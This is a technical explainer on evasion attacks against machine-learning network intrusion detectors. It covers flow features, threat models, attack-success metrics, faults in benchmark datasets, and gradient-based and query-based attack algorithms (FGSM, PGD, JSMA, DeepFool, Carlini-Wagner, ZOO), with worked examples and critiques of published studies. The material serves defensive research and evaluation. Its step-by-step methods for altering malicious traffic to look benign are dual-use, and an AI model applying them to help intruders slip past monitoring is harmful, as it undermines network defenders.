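# Evasion attacks on machine-learning network intrusion detectors, and the learners that resist them

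## How learned intrusion detectors work and how evasion is measured

A network intrusion detection system is a device or program that monitors traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when some of it looks like an intrusion, such as a port scan, a flood of requests meant to bring down a server, or repeated password guesses. Older systems compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns that experts wrote down after earlier intrusions. According to *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024), signatures raise few false alarms but miss anything new. Many newer systems therefore use a trained classifier, either alone or alongside signatures. A training algorithm fits a rule that separates examples of benign traffic from examples of malicious traffic.

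An attacker can get an intrusion past such a rule by changing malicious traffic slightly, so that its measurements fall on the benign side. Researchers have spent years testing how often this works, and they disagree about which kinds of classifier resist it best, partly because they measure evasion differently.

### From packets to an alert

Suppose an outside machine is guessing passwords on a company's server. It opens a connection, sends a few guesses, receives a few refusals and closes the connection, all within six seconds and about thirty packets. Many detectors work from a summary of the connection and never read the contents of its packets. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) explains that encryption often hides the contents and that reading every packet takes a lot of computing power.

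A program called a flow exporter writes the summary, known as a flow record. It groups packets that share five values (source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol) and writes one row of numbers when the connection closes or times out. For the password guesser, the row might contain a duration of 6 seconds, 16 packets and 2,100 bytes sent, 14 packets and 2,900 bytes received, and other statistics such as the average gap between packets. The number of statistics depends on who built the dataset. In *Network Intrusion Datasets*, Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) surveyed 89 public datasets and found feature sets ranging from 10 or 15 columns to more than 100.

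The choice of exporter also affects the rows. The common formats NetFlow and IPFIX use an "active timeout", which splits a long connection into several records. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) reports that CICFlowMeter, the exporter behind one of the most popular research datasets, has no standard active timeout. One long download can therefore produce one row with one tool and several with another.

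A careful analyst removes some columns before training. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, drops addresses, ports and timestamps. In a laboratory recording, all the password guessing may come from one machine on one afternoon, so a classifier could detect it by memorising the machine's address without learning anything about password guessing itself.

The remaining columns have wildly different ranges, so the next step puts them on a common scale. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, uses min-max scaling, which maps every feature to the interval from 0 to 1:

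scaled x = (x − smallest x) / (largest x − smallest x)

If durations run from 0 to 120 seconds, the six-second connection gets 0.05.

This scaling step matters for evasion because researchers state the perturbation budget ε, the largest change an attack function may make to a feature, in scaled units. With ε = 0.1, the duration may change by 12 seconds, and a byte count with a maximum of one gigabyte may change by 100 megabytes, which is enormous for a connection of a few kilobytes. Zaro takes logarithms before scaling, so its budget lets an attack multiply 1 + |x| by up to exp(εσ), where σ is the feature's standard deviation on the log scale. At ε = 0.2, the median multiplier is 1.9. Two studies that both report ε = 0.2 may therefore have allowed quite different changes.

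The classifier turns the scaled row into a score, say 0.93, and the detector raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. The alert goes to a console, where an analyst decides what to do about it. Zaro sets the threshold so that 1% of benign validation records exceed it. Even a rate this low can produce many false alarms, because so much of the traffic is benign. In an example from Goldschmidt and Chudá with one malicious record per 100 benign ones, a detector that catches 99% of intrusions and wrongly flags 1% of benign traffic produces 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. Lowering any detector's threshold catches more intrusions but also raises more false alarms, so two detection rates can be compared fairly only at the same false-positive rate.

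### The learners

The simplest kind of learner is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis are both linear models and differ mainly in how they find the weights. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between benign and malicious training records, and a mathematical function called a kernel allows that boundary to curve. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training records closest to the new one and takes a vote among their labels, without fitting a boundary.

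A decision tree classifies a connection through a series of threshold tests, such as whether it lasted longer than 4.2 seconds or whether the client sent fewer than 20 packets. The tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of those thresholds. Single trees are brittle, so practitioners usually combine them. Bagged ensembles such as the random forest train many trees, each on a different random sample of the records, and average their outputs. Boosted ensembles such as XGBoost and LightGBM train trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

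A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear step after each layer. Small changes in a feature generally produce small changes in the score, so it is possible to compute a gradient, which shows how the score changes as each feature increases. Trees have no useful gradient.

Anomaly detectors train only on benign traffic and flag whatever fits it badly. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record and rebuilds it, and a large rebuilding error counts as suspicious. An isolation forest flags records that take few random cuts to separate from the rest. The literature uses the word "anomaly" loosely. Alatawi describes machine-learning detectors in general as anomaly-based, although all fifteen learners in that study train on labelled intrusions. The narrow sense is more useful because a detector trained without intrusions will fail in different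 ways from one trained with them.

### Evasion, and what the other side knows

Evasion means altering malicious traffic so that an already trained detector calls it benign, whereas poisoning means corrupting the data from which the detector learns. An attack function is an algorithm that computes the alteration. It takes a malicious record x and returns a record x*, and it succeeds if the classifier calls x* benign while every feature i stays within the budget:

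|x*ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Some attack functions work without a fixed budget and search for the smallest change that flips the verdict.

This definition applies to feature space, the numbers that the classifier reads. An intruder works in problem space, on the packets from which the exporter calculates those numbers. Apruzzese and colleagues use duration as an example. A feature-space attack function raises the duration value in the row, but an intruder outside the detector cannot edit the row and has to change the malicious program so that the exporter calculates a longer duration from its packets. A feature-space test therefore measures how sensitive a classifier is to changes in its inputs, but does not show whether real traffic could produce those inputs. Alatawi states explicitly that the study's results are feature-space results.

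An attack function's chance of success also depends on what the attacker knows about the trained model and its internal settings, the list of features, and the training data. A white-box test assumes full knowledge of the model, a black-box test assumes no knowledge of its internals, and a grey-box test falls in between.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can observe. Some need the detector's score for every record they try, and some need only its benign or malicious label. Others need no response from the detector: they compute altered records on a substitute model, called a surrogate, and rely on those records also evading the target. Researchers use "black-box" for all of these. Zaro applies it to a search that reads the target's score after each change, and Alatawi applies it to records that a surrogate produced without any response from the target. These are very different attacks,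 and a reader can't tell from the term alone which one a detector withstood.

Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the most realistic attacker on an ordinary company network can guess some of the detector's features, has neither the model nor its training data, and gets no feedback, because alerts go only to administrators. They also found that few studies up to March 2021 assumed an attacker this limited. Their conclusion is based on how organisations deploy detectors, not on a count of real intrusions, but it is still reason to expect studies that assume a stronger attacker to justify that choice. White-box results show what could happen if an outsider knew everything about the detector, which is useful for a defender to know but a poor estimate of everyday risk.

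### Counting what gets through

Four counts describe a detector's performance on a test set. True positives (TP) are malicious records that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are malicious records that it misses. True negatives (TN) are benign records that it passes, and false positives (FP) are benign records that it flags. From these follow the two standard measures, and a third measure covers evasion:

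attack recall = TP / (TP + FN)

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

attack success rate (ASR) = altered malicious records classified as benign / all altered malicious records

Plain accuracy is nearly useless for evaluating these detectors. In the data Alatawi uses, 81.8% of records are benign, so a detector that never raises an alert is 81.8% accurate, even though its attack recall is zero and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

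Suppose two detectors are tested on the same 1,000 malicious records before and after alteration. The first flags 980 before and 700 after, so its attack recall falls by 28 points, from 98% to 70%. The second flags 430 before and 400 after, so its recall falls by only 3 points, from 43% to 40%. The second detector misses 600 altered intrusions (an ASR of 60%) and the first misses 300 (an ASR of 30%), so ranking them by the size of the drop would wrongly make the second look more resistant. A small drop is a good sign only if the detector was catching the intrusions before they were altered. In Alatawi's tests, linear discriminant analysis did start with an attack recall of 0.43.

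ASR depends on which records are counted. The formula above divides by all altered records, so it equals one minus the attack recall on those records. A study could instead count only the records that the detector had flagged before alteration. If the records each detector missed at first stay missed, the first detector's rate becomes 280 out of 980, or 29%, and the second's becomes 30 out of 430, or 7%, which reverses their ranking. The rate over all altered records measures how many altered intrusions get through, while the rate over previously flagged records measures how often alteration hides an intrusion the detector had caught. A reader cannot interpret a study's ASR without knowing which denominator it used.

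It also matters which records go into the "after" measurement. Alatawi's test set for robustness mixes altered malicious records with unaltered ones. If the example did the same, with 1,000 of each, the first detector would flag 1,680 out of 2,000, and its recall would read 84%. The 28-point fall would look like 14. Balanced accuracy shrinks the effect again, because benign records do not change and half of the measure stays put. (Alatawi's averages fit this exactly: attack recall falls by 0.20 and balanced accuracy by 0.10.)

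Some researchers would rather have one number. Alatawi proposes a Robustness Index:

RI = (balanced accuracy + macro-F1 − ASR + 1) / 3

Macro-F1 combines precision, the share of records given a label that actually belong to that class, with recall, and averages the result over the classes. The index runs from 0 to 1. Because balanced accuracy and macro-F1 both already include the altered records, each successful evasion counts against a detector three times. Different weights could also change the ranking of detectors with similar scores. Attack recall before and after alteration and the false-positive rate are more informative than the index.

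### The datasets and their faults

All of these numbers come from collections of labelled traffic, and the same few collections turn up again and again. Goldschmidt and Chudá downloaded the data and counted for themselves. For four of the most common ones they give these figures, with label columns included:

| Dataset | Year of traffic | Records | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 1998 | 126,000 for training, 22,500 for testing | 43 |
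| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | 2.54 million | 49 |
| CICIDS2017 | 2017 | 3.1 million | 79 |
| NF-UQ-NIDS | 2015, 2017 and 2018 | 11.99 million | 15 |

All four consist of traffic that researchers staged on test networks, because real traffic is private and hard to label. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) examines seven popular datasets, including UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, and finds six recurring faults. Intrusions vary too little because a tool ran with one fixed configuration. Single features reveal the label. Some labels are wrong, and others are too vague to show what the class contains. Failed intrusions leave thousands of near-identical rows, and network glitches create meaningless variety. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) repeats this list and adds that the faults correlate strongly with poor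 generalisation in operational networks. This claim goes further than Flood and colleagues' own summary, which links the faults to poor diversity, unclear labels and poorly defined standards of generalisation.

NSL-KDD is by far the oldest of the group. Flood and colleagues left it out of their audit because it derives from the DARPA recordings of the late 1990s, which researchers have long known to be faulty. A detector's score on NSL-KDD measures performance on intrusions and ordinary network use that predate most of today's applications.

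The giveaway problem is severe in UNSW-NB15. Two kinds of feature, the protocol and the time-to-live (a counter that limits how many routers a packet may pass), separate benign from malicious records with 98% accuracy because of the test network, not the intrusions themselves. Flood and colleagues altered only a few such features, without using any model's gradient, and fooled every model they tried, including decision trees that had mostly withstood a published gradient-based attack function. Because such a crude attack scores 100%, the dataset cannot be used to determine which attack function is better.

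CICIDS2017 has had the closest scrutiny. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) traced its rows back to the packets. A TCP connection ends when both sides have sent a closing packet, but CICFlowMeter ended the record at the first one. The leftover packets became a separate record with the same label, and such fragments make up 25.9% of the dataset. The labels also depended only on addresses and times, so any connection between the attacking machine and its victim during the attack window counted as malicious, even if it carried nothing malicious. After the researchers repaired the records and checked for actual content, the web password-guessing class shrank from 1,507 records to 151.

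These problems did not show in overall accuracy. A random forest scored 0.99 on both the original and the repaired data, although its F1-score on botnet traffic rose from 0.60 to 0.99. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* later reported further errors in CICIDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, ranging from how the intrusions were staged to how the data was labelled.

Even a corrected release of the dataset needs cleaning. Zaro started from one with 2.1 million usable records and removed 384,774 that were exact duplicates or had conflicting labels. This left only 7,695 distinct port-scan records, compared with 159,023 in Engelen and colleagues' repaired version. Duplicates inflate scores because a random split puts copies of the same row in both the training and test data. Splitting by time is a stricter test. It lowered the detection rate of one of Zaro's neural networks from 99.9%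 to 96.2%, even with no records altered to evade detection.

NF-UQ-NIDS merges several earlier datasets and describes all their traffic with the same NetFlow features, which removes one obstacle to comparison. By Goldschmidt and Chudá's dates, its newest traffic was already eight years old when Alatawi's study called it recent. Flood and colleagues point out that changing the features doesn't change the design of the underlying recording, so flaws in the old traffic remain. The newest dataset in regular use, ACI-IoT-2023 from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, contains traffic from Internet-of-Things devices. It was not among the seven datasets that Flood and colleagues audited, so good scores on it deserve the same suspicion that good scores on CICIDS2017 deserved before 2021.

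Scores from different datasets therefore don't show which detector is more resistant. The classifiers take different features as input. *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (2021) compared four widely used datasets and found only three features common to all of them. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) notes that the exporter Argus produced the records in UNSW-NB15, while CICFlowMeter produced those in CICIDS2017. The staged intrusions also differ in kind and difficulty, and a budget of ε = 0.1 allows a different change in a feature's original units when the feature's range differs. If attacks have an ASR of 20% against one detector on NSL-KDD and 40% against another on CICIDS2017, the two detectors may be equally resistant, or the second may be more resistant.

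Even studies that use the same dataset may not be comparable. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) tabulated how different studies had used CICIDS2017 and found no two with the same mix of classes: some merged classes, some dropped them, and some kept only a sample. Many datasets also lack a fixed division into training and test data, so each team makes its own. Comparisons are trustworthy only within a single study, where every learner is tested on the same records and the same altered copies, at the same false-positive rate.

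## Attacks computed from the model's gradients

An attacker with a complete copy of a neural network can calculate whether to raise or lower each feature of a malicious record to make it look more benign. Training already involves most of this calculation, since it measures the network's error with a loss function and uses gradients to find how each weight should change to reduce the loss. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) points out that an attack can keep the weights fixed and use gradients to change the input instead.

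Five gradient-based attacks recur in the intrusion-detection literature. Researchers designed all five for images between 2014 and 2017. The attacks differ mainly in what counts as a small change.

A small linear detector illustrates the differences. Suppose it multiplies three scaled features by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and adds the results. For one malicious record the sum is 0.5 above the threshold, so the detector raises an alert, and the attacker has to lower the sum by 0.5. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, so lowering the first feature by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.2, raising the second by 0.1 reduces it by 0.1, and lowering the third by 0.1 reduces it by 0.05.

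### Pushing every feature at once

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps only its direction. Every feature with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by exactly ε, the largest change FGSM allows to any one feature, in whichever direction increases the loss.

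In the example, FGSM lowers the first and third features by ε and raises the second by ε. The score falls by (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 3.5ε. A budget of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.35, which is too little to reach the threshold. The record reaches it at ε = 0.5 / 3.5 = 0.143. No attack function can do better against a linear model under the same cap. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for logistic regression.

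Such small changes are enough because their effects add up across features. If a linear model has n features with an average absolute weight of m, FGSM shifts the score by εmn, so for a fixed ε the shift grows with the number of features. The example has three features and an average weight of 1.17. A detector with 80 features and the same average weight would need an ε of only about 0.005 to lower its score by the same 0.5. Random noise of the same size shifts the score much less because its effects in different features tend to cancel.

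FGSM is an approximation for neural networks because they are not linear. It treats the loss as linear within a distance ε of the record. This worked well on images of handwritten digits in 2014, when one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered with ε = 0.25.

The formula above pushes a record away from its correct class without aiming at any other. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the targeted form, which moves towards a chosen class t:

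x* = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, t))

With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks give the same result under the usual loss, since lowering the probability of the malicious class raises that of the benign class. But if the detector also classifies the type of intrusion, an untargeted attack may turn a port scan into a ping sweep, which is a classification error but still raises an alert.

Two methods also go by nearly the same name. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), another survey, describes a variant that uses the raw gradient without taking its sign, so ε no longer limits the change to each feature. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) gives this variant's formula under the heading FGSM. A value of ε chosen for one formula therefore can't be carried over to the other.

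Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many short ones and recalculates the gradient after each. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here L is the loss, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any feature outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. Suppose the attacker of the linear detector has a budget of 0.1 and takes steps of 0.04. After two steps, each feature has moved by 0.08. A third step would bring the total change to 0.12, so the projection reduces it to 0.1. The score falls by 0.35, the same as under FGSM, because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere. PGD can improve on FGSM only where the model is nonlinear, so the gap between their results roughly indicates how poorly a linear approximation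 fits the network.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD tends to get stuck at a poor solution by starting it from 100,000 random points within the budget for a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would find much better solutions, and many researchers therefore treat PGD as the standard test. But the evidence comes from neural networks that classify small images from two datasets. It may not extend to flow records, which mix smooth quantities such as duration with codes such as the protocol number.

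A detector that survives FGSM may be resistant, or it may only have misleading gradients. *Adversarial Examples* describes networks that, after training on FGSM's output, withstood white-box attacks better than black-box ones. The training had made the gradients near each input uninformative, an effect known as gradient masking, but inputs altered without using those gradients still fooled the networks.

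### Changing as few features as possible

The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) counts change differently. Papernot and colleagues put no small cap on how far a feature may move, and instead limit how many features move at all. Their method needs the derivative of every class output F_j with respect to every feature x_i. From this table of derivatives (the Jacobian) it gives each feature a score for the target class t, which for an intruder is "benign":

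S[i] = 0, if ∂F_t/∂x_i < 0 or Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i > 0

S[i] = (∂F_t/∂x_i) · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i|, otherwise

A feature scores above zero only if raising it increases the benign output and decreases the sum of the other outputs. The attack function changes the highest-scoring feature by a fixed amount, recalculates the derivatives and repeats until the network classifies the input as benign or the number of changed features reaches its limit. A second map, with the signs reversed, shows which features to lower.

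In the linear example, the size of the change depends on which map the attacker uses. With the map for raising features, only the second feature helps, and it must rise by 0.5. With the map for lowering features, the first has the steepest slope and must fall by 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. Changing one feature is enough in both cases, but an attacker who can only add to traffic needs a change twice as large.

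On digit images, Papernot and colleagues found that too few pixels passed the test on their own, so they scored pixels in pairs. For example, one pixel might raise the target output by 5 but also raise the others by 0.1, while a second lowers the target by 0.5 and the others by 6. Neither passes alone, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9, so the pair passes. With pairs, the method produced the chosen wrong digit 97.10% of the time in 2015 and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average. Its drawback is the computation needed to recalculate the derivatives after every change.

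### Taking the shortest route across the boundary

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), has no budget. It looks for the smallest change that flips the verdict, measured as Euclidean distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If f(x) is the score relative to the threshold, the shortest route for a linear model runs straight at the boundary:

r = −f(x) / ‖w‖² · w

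Here r is the change to the record, w is the list of weights, and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. In the example this sum is 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25, so the changes are −0.190, +0.095 and −0.048. Their Euclidean length is 0.5 / √5.25 = 0.218. Features with larger weights change more, whereas FGSM changes all features equally.

For a neural network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient at the current point, takes the step that would reach the boundary if the network were linear, and repeats from the new point until the predicted class changes. It then moves slightly further, because the steps tend to end on the boundary itself. With several classes, it steps toward the nearest boundary, so a port scan may again be labelled as another intrusion. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest possible change.

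In the 2015 DeepFool paper's tests, DeepFool's changes to images were about a fifth as large as FGSM's, and about a tenth as large on large photographs. The tests measured both methods by Euclidean distance, which favours DeepFool because DeepFool minimises that distance and FGSM does not. The paper also gives a version of DeepFool that minimises the largest change to any single feature. Applied to the linear detector, this version moves every feature by 0.143, exactly as FGSM does.

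Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's method of 2017 also keeps the Euclidean distance small, but it treats evasion as a single optimisation problem. Zafar, Malik and Ul Haque (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attacks on DL-Based NIDS*, restate its objective:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ + c · max( max_{i≠t} Z(x+δ)_i − Z(x+δ)_t , −κ )

The change is δ, and Z is the network's raw class scores before they are converted to probabilities. The first term is the Euclidean size of the change. The brackets contain the lead of the highest-scoring other class over the target class, here "benign". If the lead is positive, the record has not yet evaded the detector, and the constant c sets how heavily that counts. If c is too small, the best solution is to leave the record unchanged. If c is large, the optimiser makes bigger changes where they are needed to evade the detector.

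The constant κ sets the margin by which the record must be classified as benign. With κ = 0, the shortest successful change to the linear record is again 0.218. With κ = 0.5, the score must fall by 1.0 in all, and the distance doubles to 0.436. An attacker might accept the larger change because it leaves some margin for error.

DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner can succeed on almost any record against an undefended network by making the change larger, so their success rate means little without the average distance between the original and altered records.

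### What "most effective" means

The linear detector gives three different answers to the question of how much an attacker has to change:

| Aim | Changes to the three features | Features changed | Euclidean distance | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest features (JSMA) | −0.250, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Shortest distance (DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner) | −0.190, +0.095, −0.048 | 3 | 0.218 | 0.190 |
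| Smallest cap on every feature (FGSM, PGD) | −0.143, +0.143, −0.143 | 3 | 0.247 | 0.143 |

Each row divides 0.5 by a different measure of the weights: the largest weight (2), the square root of the sum of squares (2.29) or the sum of the absolute values (3.5). Each row has the smallest change in its own column. If a tester caps every feature's change at 0.15, only the attack in the last row evades the detector. If the limit is a Euclidean distance of 0.22, only the attack in the middle row does, and if only one feature may change, only the attack in the first row does. The detector and the record are the same in all three tests, so calling an attack "the most effective" is meaningless unless the study states how it measures change.

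The table assumes that an attack can change each feature as far as it needs to. The six-second connection described earlier has a scaled duration of 0.05, so lowering it by 0.25 would make the duration negative. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* imposes this limit by requiring every altered value to stay between 0 and 1. When a feature is near the edge of that range, an attacker has to change other features, which can increase all three measures of the change.

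### Rankings on recorded traffic

Early experiments on network data produced contradictory rankings of the attacks, as the worked example suggests they would. Pacheco and Sun (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe a 2018 study by Wang that tested FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD. Targeted FGSM did the most damage and Carlini-Wagner the least. Pacheco and Sun then ran three of these methods on two newer datasets, UNSW-NB15 and Bot-IoT (a laboratory recording of botnet traffic among simulated Internet-of-Things devices). They gave the attacker full knowledge of a multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network) and averaged the results over ten runs.

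| Dataset | Attack function | Network's accuracy | Features changed per record | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | FGSM | 72% → 39% | 162 of 206 | 5 seconds |
| UNSW-NB15 | JSMA | 72% → 38% | 22 of 206 | 9 min 34 s |
| UNSW-NB15 | Carlini-Wagner | 72% → 21% | 133 of 206 | 51 min 24 s |
| Bot-IoT | FGSM | 90% → 37% | 34 of 65 | 33 seconds |
| Bot-IoT | JSMA | 94% → 48% | 28 of 65 | 16 min 5 s |
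| Bot-IoT | Carlini-Wagner | 90% → 43% | 42 of 65 | 2 h 14 min |

Carlini-Wagner did the most damage on UNSW-NB15, and FGSM did the most on Bot-IoT. By number of features JSMA wins on both: on UNSW-NB15 it matched FGSM's damage while changing 22 features instead of 162. By computing time FGSM wins easily. (The two starting accuracies for Bot-IoT are as Pacheco and Sun report them.)

The dataset's faults also affect the UNSW-NB15 results in the table. For each of the three methods, the ten features altered most include two based on time-to-live, one of the giveaways that Flood and colleagues found in this dataset. Some of the damage in the table probably comes from that giveaway, which would make all three methods look more effective than they are.

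Newer work has not settled how these attacks rank. Zafar and colleagues compared Carlini-Wagner with JSMA on CICDDoS2019, a dataset of floods sent from many machines at once. They used 80 features and 227,148 records, roughly half of them benign. They computed the altered records on a surrogate network and then tried them on a second network trained on the same data, so this was not a white-box test of the target. At the strongest settings, the target's accuracy fell from 98.45% to 67.12% under Carlini-Wagner and to 72.54% under JSMA.

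Zafar and colleagues report these results as drops of 31.33 and 26.58 points. The second figure is wrong for the target because they subtracted from the surrogate's clean accuracy of 99.12%. The target's own drop is 25.91 points. More seriously, they give the target's recall under JSMA as 72% in one place and 25% in another. They also state that 82.18% of the floods passed as benign, which would put recall at about 18%. Combined with their figure for benign traffic, that recall implies an accuracy of about 54%, so it can't describe the same test as the 72.54% accuracy.

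JSMA's altered records also harmed the target (72.54%) more than the surrogate on which the researchers had computed them (78.65%). One would expect the reverse, and the paper doesn't explain the result. Carlini-Wagner does better on most of the paper's measures, but the two methods had no common budget. JSMA could change up to 30% of the features, while the settings for Carlini-Wagner controlled c and κ. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which method is stronger at the same amount of change.

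### Two neural networks under white-box attack

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, holding the budget fixed and varying only the method and the network. They used ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1,231,411 flow records in twelve classes, one benign and eleven malicious. They trained on 80% of the records and tested on the other 246,283, with the same mix of classes in both parts. The simulated attacker knew each neural network completely. FGSM took its single step, PGD took 40 steps from the unaltered record, and both used budgets of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

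Raj and colleagues call one network a convolutional neural network (CNN), a design that slides small filters along its input. But they describe six fully connected layers of 256 units each and no convolution, which makes it an ordinary feedforward network. The other is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design that carries information from one step of a sequence to the next. Here each record is a sequence of one step, so there is no earlier step to carry information from. The results therefore compare two architectures that process one record at a time, and do not show whether convolution or memory helps a detector resist evasion.

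Accuracy over all twelve classes fell as follows:

| Network and attack function | Unaltered | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CNN", FGSM | 99.1% | 95.5% | 56.1% | 49.5% |
| "CNN", PGD | 99.1% | 85.4% | 45.3% | 28.7% |
| LSTM, FGSM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 58.3% | 51.3% |
| LSTM, PGD | 99.4% | 68.6% | 49.0% | 29.6% |

PGD reduced accuracy more than FGSM in every pairing, often by a large margin. Testing the LSTM with only FGSM at the smallest budget would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by 16 points. Under PGD at ε = 0.1, both networks' accuracy fell below 35.8%, which is what labeling every record a port scan would achieve.

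Raj and colleagues recommend the "CNN" for deployment and credit it with more consistent resistance. The table supports them only at ε = 0.01, where its lead is 10 to 17 points. At the two larger budgets the LSTM has the higher accuracy under both attack functions, by one to four points. (The study also included a random forest, which fell to 26.8% at ε = 0.01 on records computed against the "CNN".)

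The budgets are smaller than they look. Raj and colleagues scaled features by z-score, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

scaled x = (x − mean) / standard deviation

They describe ε = 0.01 as 1% of the normalised feature range, but under z-score scaling it is one hundredth of a standard deviation. If durations run from 0 to 120 seconds with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, ε = 0.1 allows a change of 1 second under z-score scaling and 12 seconds under min-max scaling. Since a standard deviation cannot exceed half the range, a z-score budget allows at most half the change that the same ε allows under min-max scaling, and far less for features with a few huge values. The "CNN" therefore lost half its accuracy after changes that would count as tiny in most min-max studies.

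Some of the changed features make little sense as targets. The inputs include the flow identifier, both port numbers and the timestamp, and Zaro drops columns like these before training. Raj and colleagues converted the identifier and the protocol to numbers, which the attack functions then shifted by fractions. The networks may have lost accuracy partly because these shifts broke shortcuts they had memorised. Repeating the test without these columns would show how much of the loss this explains.

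The study also reports a robustness measure under the name CLEVER. CLEVER is meant to estimate the smallest change that would fool a given network, but Raj and colleagues calculated the average distance between records of the same class. That calculation does not use the model, so the result cannot show which network is harder to fool.

The accuracies also can't be converted into attack success rates (ASRs). The researchers altered the benign test records as well as the malicious ones, so an error may be a missed intrusion, a false alarm or one intrusion mistaken for another. Only missed intrusions count as evasion. The class counts do give an upper limit on the ASR, since 179,984 of the 246,283 test records were malicious. When the "CNN" scored 95.5% under FGSM, it misclassified about 11,100 records. Even if all of them were intrusions classified as benign, the ASR would be 6.2%. At ε =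 0.1, accuracy was 49.5%, so the ASR could be anywhere from zero to 69%.

Raj and colleagues argue that a model that withstands white-box attacks must also withstand weaker black-box ones. That would be true of the strongest possible white-box attack, but gradient masking can defeat FGSM and PGD without making a model safe. The networks here failed badly against both methods at the larger budgets, so their weakness is real in feature space. If a network had passed, a tester would still have needed to try attacks that don't use gradients.

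## Attacks by query, search and generative model

Some evasion methods do not use the target's gradients, so they can attack decision trees, as well as neural networks whose gradients mislead FGSM and PGD. The attacker submits an altered record (a query), reads the score or label that the detector returns, and uses it to choose the next alteration. Some methods need a few hundred queries per record and others need about a hundred thousand, and this number largely determines who could use them outside a laboratory.

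### Estimating a slope from scores

Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) has the same objective as Carlini-Wagner. It cannot calculate the slope of this objective, so it measures the slope one feature at a time. For feature i, it submits two copies of the record, one with the feature slightly higher and one with it slightly lower:

ĝᵢ = [f(x + l·eᵢ) − f(x − l·eᵢ)] / (2l)

Here f is the objective, which the attacker computes from the detector's scores, l is a small constant, and eᵢ is a change to feature i alone. In the example of the linear detector with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, l is 0.01 and f is the score itself. The two copies for the first feature are 0.02 apart and their scores differ by 0.04, so the estimated slope is 2, which equals the feature's weight.

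With the value of f at the current record, ZOO can also estimate the curvature:

ĥᵢ = [f(x + l·eᵢ) − 2f(x) + f(x − l·eᵢ)] / l²

ZOO moves the feature by −η·ĝᵢ/ĥᵢ if the curvature ĥᵢ is positive and by −η·ĝᵢ otherwise, where η is the step size. NSL-KDD has 121 features once researchers convert its categories to numbers, so measuring every slope once would take 242 queries. ZOO therefore picks one feature at random for each update and uses about two queries on it.

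ZOO depends on scores that respond to small changes in the input. A decision tree gives both copies of the input the same score unless one of its thresholds lies between them. When the scores are the same, the estimated slope is zero, so ZOO has no direction to follow.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimate the gradient of the detector's score by shifting all the features at once in many random directions and averaging those directions, with more weight on the ones that improved the score. PGD then uses this estimate in place of the true gradient.

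### Following the boundary from labels

A detector may reveal only the label, "benign" or "malicious". Label-based methods start with a record that the detector already calls benign and bring it as close as possible to the malicious record x:

minimise ‖x* − x‖, subject to the detector labelling x* benign

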